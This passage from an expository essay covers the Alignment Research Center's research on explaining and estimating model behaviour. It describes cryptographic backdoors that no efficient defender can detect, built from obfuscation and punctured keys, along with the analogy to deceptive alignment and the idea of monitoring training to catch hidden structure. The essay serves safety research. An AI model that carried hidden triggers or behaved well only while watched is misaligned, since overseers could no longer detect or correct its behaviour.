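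A construction record would be the short, slow end of such a series, and the circuit itself the long, fast end. For obfuscated circuits, there may be nothing useful in between. With local mixing, storing the circuit from halfway through the process would halve the time needed to finish it. But that circuit already has about as many gates as the finished one, so storing it saves no space and reveals no more about what the circuit does.

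The Alignment Research Center (ARC) considers a stricter form of the idea as a route to the MSP. It calls parameters θ efficiently compressible if a significantly shorter program can rebuild them in time O(|θ|). ARC hopes that an estimator that works for random parameters will also work for all parameters that aren't efficiently compressible. For those that are, the estimator would receive the compressed version as advice.

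This plan could fail if the obfuscator takes |θ|² steps. Rerunning it would then be too slow to count as an efficient compression, and if no other efficient compression exists, the obfuscated circuit counts as having no structure under the plan. The estimator would get no advice and output about 1/2, even though the circuit ignores x. This would defeat the compression plan but not refute the MSP, because the original circuit could still serve as advice.

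So far ARC's successes involve models with no planted structure. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study multilayer perceptrons (basic neural networks) with random weights. Their method tracks summary statistics of each layer's activity, such as means and correlations, instead of running inputs through the network. For networks of width n and fixed depth, they prove that it can reach a small enough target error about n times as fast as sampling. In tests at width 256, it was sometimes over 100 times as efficient. This is good evidence that mechanistic estimates can compete with sampling, but random weights need no advice, so the result doesn't test whether advice can convey structure.

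ARC still does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of that kind. Winer thinks that finding good toy examples would be very valuable, and that continued failure to find any would be a serious warning sign.

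## If an explanation exists, can it be found from the finished circuit?

If indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist, some circuits have short explanations that no efficient algorithm can find by examining the circuit. For example, the obfuscated constant circuit in the fourth section has a short proof that it always outputs 1, but nobody can feasibly find that proof without the obfuscator's random bits. This is the most serious problem cryptography poses for ARC's plans, because ARC wants to use explanations, which requires finding them. ARC's reply is to collect the explanation while the circuit is being made.

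### The hope that explaining costs no more than training

In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022), Paul Christiano describes the Alignment Research Center's original hope for finding explanations. Given a formal definition of an explanation and a way to check one, finding explanations would be a search problem, much like finding a good model. Christiano first supposes that an explanation never needs more parameters than the model. GPT-3, an early large language model, has 175 billion parameters, so under this assumption, explaining why it associates "happy" with "smile" would take at most 175 billion parameters.

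If a random search found the model, a random search can also find the explanation. For example, if only one 30-bit string describes a working model, finding it takes about a billion tries. Finding an explanation of 30 bits or fewer takes at most about a billion more, provided that checking an explanation takes no more computation than testing a model.

A local search makes small random changes to a model and keeps those that improve it. For the argument to hold, updating a good explanation of the model at each step must take no larger a change than the one made to the model. If about one in a thousand random changes improves the model, the explainer should also need only about a thousand tries per step. Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, is harder to analyse, but Christiano thought an argument covering local search would probably extend to it.

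Cryptography does not undermine the random-search version. A circuit of a million gates takes about 25 million bits to describe, so a random search would need around 2^(25 million) tries to find a particular one. An explainer with that much time could run the circuit on all 2^300 inputs. But designers compute obfuscated circuits in polynomial time rather than finding them by random search, and an explainer given only the finished circuit and the same amount of time cannot find the explanation.

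Christiano also saw a problem unrelated to obfuscation. An explanation can be longer than the model it explains. His example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. Patterns in the grid can correlate distant cells. For example, a glider is a group of five live cells that moves diagonally, so activity in one place predicts activity further along its path. The rule takes perhaps 200 bits to write down, but explaining a correlation between two distant cells might require describing a pattern of 250 cells.

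His solution is that gliders only cause a noticeable correlation if the grid is big enough for them to appear often by chance. An explainer that examines random patches of cells for about as long as the model spends simulating the grid will therefore find gliders too. For example, one particular glider with an empty border fills a 5 × 5 patch. If each cell is equally likely to be on or off, a random patch matches it with probability 2^(−25), or about one in 34 million. A grid of a billion cells starts with about 30 such patches, and the explainer should find one after about 34 million tries.

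Christiano therefore conjectured that finding an explanation is no harder than finding and running the model. He thought this was plausible, and said ARC had not yet found a clear counterexample. Obfuscated circuits are counterexamples if the explainer sees only the finished circuit, but they may not be if the explainer works in parallel with the search for the model, which is what Christiano had in mind.

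### A game about hidden triggers

A backdoor is a change to a function that makes it behave differently on a secret input, called the trigger. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed in 2022 that, under cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect by examining the finished model.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task. The defender sees the function together with one input, and only has to decide whether that input is the trigger. Functions in this game read n bits and output one. It has four steps:

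1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a probability distribution over inputs and a function f from some class F.
2. The trigger x* is drawn at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from F. It must differ from f at x*, but a random input from the distribution may expose a difference with probability at most ε.
4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with x*. The defender has to say which.

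The defender has a full description of the function it receives and can draw more random inputs. It wins automatically if the coin selects an f* that breaks the rules. The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, where random guessing wins half the time.

It matters that the attacker chooses f before seeing x*. Suppose F contains the functions that output 1 on exactly one input. If the attacker could see x* first, it could pick an f that outputs 1 only at x*, and an f* that outputs 1 only at some other random input. Whether the defender received f or f*, it would see a function with its single 1 in a random place, along with an unrelated random input, so it could only guess which function it had.

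### A defender with unlimited time

With unlimited time, the defender's success depends almost entirely on how flexible the class F is. The standard measure is the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in F can produce every possible pattern of outputs. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable confidence is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender therefore wins almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/VC(F).

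The defender can win by predicting what the function should output at the given input from its outputs on other inputs. Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. The defender runs the function on about 200,000 random inputs and gives the results to a learning algorithm, which predicts the output at the given input. At most about a fifth of these batches include an input where f and f* differ. On the other batches, the prediction is wrong at most 0.5% of the time on average. The defender repeats this with fresh batches, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and raises the alarm if the result differs from the function's actual output. With enough repetitions, the defender wins at least about 98.5% of games.

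If ε is as large as 1/VC(F), the attacker can do much better. It can use a set of inputs on which every pattern of outputs is possible, start with a random pattern, and flip the output at the trigger. The result is another random pattern, so the defender can only guess whether the output was flipped.

The learning algorithm in this proof takes exponential time. If an efficient algorithm can learn F from random examples, the same method gives an efficient defender.

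### Why efficient defenders fail against circuits

Christiano and colleagues prove that efficient defence is impossible for general circuits if one-way functions and iO exist. In that case, for any polynomial p, no polynomial-time method can win the game against polynomial-size circuits with probability at least 1/2 + 1/p(n) for all large n.

The attacker uses a pseudorandom function with a secret key K, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. One-way functions are enough to build a version whose key the attacker can "puncture" at a chosen input. The punctured key gives the correct output at every other input, but no efficient algorithm can use it to guess the output at the punctured input noticeably better than chance.

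The attacker obfuscates two programs of equal size. The first, which becomes f, computes the pseudorandom function with the key K. The second, which becomes f*, uses a key punctured at x* and has a special case that returns the wrong bit at x*, so f and f* differ on only one of the 2^n inputs.

To show that the defender can't tell them apart, the proof introduces a third program that is the same as the second, except that its special case returns the correct bit.

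- The first and third programs compute the same function, so iO makes their obfuscations indistinguishable, even to someone who knows x*.
- The third and second programs differ only in the stored bit. An efficient test that told their obfuscations apart could use the punctured key to tell the right output at x* from the wrong one, which the key's security rules out.

So an efficient defender who has x* can't tell f from f*. Since the attacker chose f before x* was drawn, pairing f with x* is no different from pairing it with a fresh random input.

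An unlimited defender would almost always win against the same attack. Suppose n = 100 and each circuit takes 25 million bits to describe. The VC dimension can't exceed the description's length in bits, so it is at most 25 million, while ε is 2^(−100). By the bound behind the voting method, an unlimited defender loses less than one game in 10^21. The finished circuit therefore contains enough evidence to win, but an efficient defender can't extract it.

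The theorem applies to explanations because any explanation that distinguishes the special case from the rest of the circuit would let the defender win. So no efficient method can reliably find such an explanation, in any language, from the finished circuit. Yet the key K is a short and sufficient explanation. Christiano and colleagues point out that anyone who has it can compute the right output and compare it with the circuit's.

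The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares backdoors to an AI system that behaves well in training and badly on rare inputs that suggest training is over. It says ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as this construction, but finds it much more plausible that training obfuscates a network in a looser sense. The analogy also has a weakness that affects the positive results. The trigger x* is random in the game, but a deceptive system's own reasoning would determine which inputs set it off, so the voting method might just train new models with the same problem.

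### Defences that look inside

Examining the mechanism works for decision trees. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time, going left or right depending on the answer, until it reaches a leaf that gives the output. Christiano and colleagues prove that if the trees have polynomially many leaves and all inputs are equally likely, the defender only needs to run the tree once on the given input and flag the input if the path to the leaf is unusually long.

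Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and ε = 2^(−60). If an input agrees with x* on every bit checked along x*'s paths in f and f*, it reaches the same two leaves, so f and f* disagree on it too. If the two paths have k steps in total, such inputs make up at least 2^(−k) of all inputs. This share can be at most 2^(−60), so k is at least 60 and at least one path has 30 or more steps.

But in f, a random input follows a path that long with probability at most 1,000 × 2^(−30), or about one in a million, so the long path is almost certainly the one in f*. A defender who raises the alarm at 30 steps is wrong in at most about one in a million games.

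This defence is faster than learning the tree. As far as Christiano and colleagues know, it is still an open question whether polynomial-size trees can be learned efficiently from uniformly random examples. The defence suggests that an explainer could sometimes succeed by following how a function computes its answer, even where learning from examples is slow.

The idea doesn't extend easily to Boolean formulas. Suppose f outputs 1 when the last two input bits are both 1. An attacker could add the condition "or the first n − 1 bits are all 1", which changes the output on only one input. Written this way, the formula has a part that is 1 on only two of the 2^n inputs, so a defender could watch for that part turning on. But Thomas Read found an equivalent formula in which every gate receives each combination of its inputs with probability at least 1/8, so a defender can't find the trigger by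 watching for rare inputs to a gate. Read used only ordinary algebra to hide the trigger, without any cryptography.

A defender might be able to undo this by rewriting the formula first. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an efficient defence exists for all polynomial-size formulas.

### Watching the circuit being made

The attacker in the impossibility theorem wins because the defender doesn't have K. The Alignment Research Center therefore suggests studying games in which the defender also sees a record of the attacker's computation. The "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle (MSP) applies the same idea to estimating a model's average output.

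Let Train be an algorithm that turns a random seed s into a model's parameters. For a neural network, s determines the initial weights and the random choice of data at each step. The principle as the Alignment Research Center states it is that for every Train there is an algorithm Explain that turns the same seed into advice. Explain may take at most a constant multiple of Train's running time. With that advice, a mechanistic estimator should match the accuracy of sampling on average over seeds:

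E_{c,s}[(Est(Train(s), Explain(s), c, ε) − E_x[M_{Train(s)}(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_{c,s}[Var_x[M_{Train(s)}(c, x)]].

The estimator has the same time limit as in the basic MSP. If Explain takes as long as Train, the total compute doubles, which ARC considers a small increase worth accepting to avoid a catastrophe.

This version easily handles the obfuscated circuit in the previous section, whose output depends on the context c but not on the input x. Explain uses the seed to choose the same key as Train, builds the original small circuit, and returns it as the advice. Explain never has to run the obfuscator, however slow or secure it is.

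ARC now plans to monitor training and record each new piece of structure as it appears, because obfuscation could defeat analysis of the finished weights. ARC believes tools need this kind of monitoring to hold up against an adversary.

Some evidence suggests that this could work for a real training method. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has studied networks with a very wide hidden layer, where the first layer is random and gradient descent trains only the second. The advice consists of tables of coefficients describing the function the network computes before its final step. ARC believes an explainer can build these tables alongside training, but in 2025 ARC was still working on a fast enough way to turn them into estimates.

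### What the training record can miss

Suppose Train contains an obfuscated circuit made by someone else and copies it into every model it produces. The seed then contains no information about how that circuit was made. The principle may still hold formally, because it only requires that a suitable Explain exist for each Train, and that Explain could have the original circuit built in. But the people running Train can't write this Explain unless the circuit's maker gives them the original.

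Under the same cryptographic assumptions, no general method can read Train's code and efficiently produce an Explain whose explanations are always specific enough to expose a special case like the one in f*. If such a method existed, a defender in the backdoor game could take the circuit it received, write a trivial Train that only outputs that circuit, and apply the method to learn whether the given input was the trigger.

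If a circuit includes imported parts, the record has to go back to whoever made them. David Matolcsi, who left ARC in January 2025, raised a practical version of this problem: an AI company might tell ARC that it no longer trains models from scratch and only further trains a base model from 2024. Matolcsi thought this could make ARC's plan fail, and that ARC might have to ask the company to start again.

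Training could also do the obfuscating itself and then delete the key. An explainer that has the seed can recreate the key, but if training creates and deletes the key between two saved copies of the weights, an explainer that sees only those copies can't recover it. The record must therefore include the training computation and its random coins.

Even a complete record contains only what the training process computed. With the textbook generator in the second section, a designer who draws a random string s never computes a proof that s lies outside the generator's image, so the record doesn't contain one. The record does show the generator's bottleneck, so in this case a heuristic explanation is easy to find even though the proof is not.

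Gradient descent poses a harder problem than a designer with an obfuscator, because it makes many small changes and the structure may never appear in a simple form that an explainer could copy. The Alignment Research Center hopes that an explainer could build up a compressed description of the model during training. According to its post on the MSP, it is unclear whether the explainer would have enough time, but the approach is worth exploring.

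### Can the explainer keep up?

Matolcsi doubted that an explanation could be found from the finished circuit. When he was at ARC, the plan was to give the explainer a fixed share of the training budget and have it explain the most important behaviour first. He thought nobody knew how to make it use the budget on the right things.

For example, a network might correctly predict that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without containing anything that connects the two. An explainer rewarded for elegant explanations could use all its available computation rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity, which the network never learned. Explaining the network could then take far more computation than training it.

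Allowing the explainer to leave some facts unexplained creates another problem. A language model completes "Barack" with "Obama" because the training data does, and nothing inside the model explains why the data is like that. But if the explainer can leave this unexplained, it might do the same with "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to", which is what ARC wants to investigate. Matolcsi put the chance that the full plan would work at close to zero, and said his former colleagues usually put it at 10–20%.

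An ARC researcher replied in 2026 that the plan no longer requires choosing what to explain, because a single explanation now has to cover the whole model. The estimator uses its running time to handle unstructured details. When the explanation needs facts about the data, ARC wants to use the simplest ones that will do. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is a simple fact. The claim that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so a learning method that prefers simple facts should not start by assuming it.

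This is a reasonable answer to the apple example, because the explainer has no reason to look for connections that training didn't find. But it doesn't show that the explainer can keep pace with gradient descent. Under the old plan, an explainer could have skipped an obfuscated part that seemed unimportant, but the new plan needs a full account, which has to cover every part that affects the model's average behaviour. The researcher agrees that the new plan looks much more ambitious.

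### Telling two causes apart

A function can also give the same output for two different reasons. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is mainly concerned with a model that predicts what a camera will show. The model might predict a smiling face because a happy person will be in the room, or because someone will tamper with the camera. In ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano asks whether there is always an efficient way to tell such causes apart. The hardest example he knows comes from testing whether numbers are prime.

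Fermat's test picks a random number a below n and computes the remainder when a^n is divided by n. If the remainder is a, n passes. The test is fast even for very large n. Every prime passes, and most other numbers fail for most choices of a. Sutherland gives the examples of 91, which fails for a = 2, and 341, which passes for a = 2 but fails for a = 3. But 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 passes for every a.

561 passes because of a coincidence among its prime factors, 3, 11 and 17. For any prime p that doesn't divide a, dividing a^(p−1) by p leaves a remainder of 1. For these three primes, p − 1 is 2, 10 and 16, all of which divide 560. So a^560 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of the three that doesn't divide a, and a^561 leaves the same remainder as a for all three. Since 561 is their product, the same is true when dividing by 561. Composite numbers that pass for every a are called Carmichael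 numbers. Because they exist, Fermat's test can't distinguish primes from all composite numbers, even if it is run for every a.

A stronger test, Rabin–Miller, can show that 561 isn't prime. If n is prime, only 1 and −1 leave a remainder of 1 when squared and divided by n. For n = 561 and a = 2, 2^280 leaves a remainder of 1, but 2^140 leaves 67. So 67 squared also leaves a remainder of 1 (67² = 8 × 561 + 1), which couldn't happen if 561 were prime. For any odd composite number, at least three-quarters of the choices of a show that it isn't prime. After 20 random choices, the chance of missing it is below one in a trillion.

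So there is an efficient way to tell the two causes apart, but the Alignment Research Center knows of no automatic way to get from Fermat's test to a stronger one. Mathematicians knew Fermat's test long before the 1970s, when they found efficient tests that also work on Carmichael numbers. The stronger tests are more complicated, so a search that finds Fermat's test could take far longer to find one of them. Christiano's argument about search would still work if a short addition to Fermat's test could specify a stronger one, for instance by indicating which parts to randomise. He thinks this is plausible for one of the known tests, but doesn't have a way to do it.

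Monitoring doesn't obviously help here. In the backdoor game, the attacker knows K, so a record of the attack contains what is needed to detect the trigger. But nobody hid anything in Fermat's test. Someone could discover it without knowing how to distinguish primes from Carmichael numbers, and a complete record of that discovery wouldn't contain a test that does so. If training produced a predictor with the same problem, monitoring the training might not reveal how to recognise tampering.

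Christiano knew of no function whose output can have two clearly different causes that no known efficient method can distinguish. But he didn't consider the lack of a counterexample strong evidence for such a sweeping claim, partly because "clearly different" has no precise definition. He thought there was perhaps a 20% chance that some formal version of the claim is both true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering.
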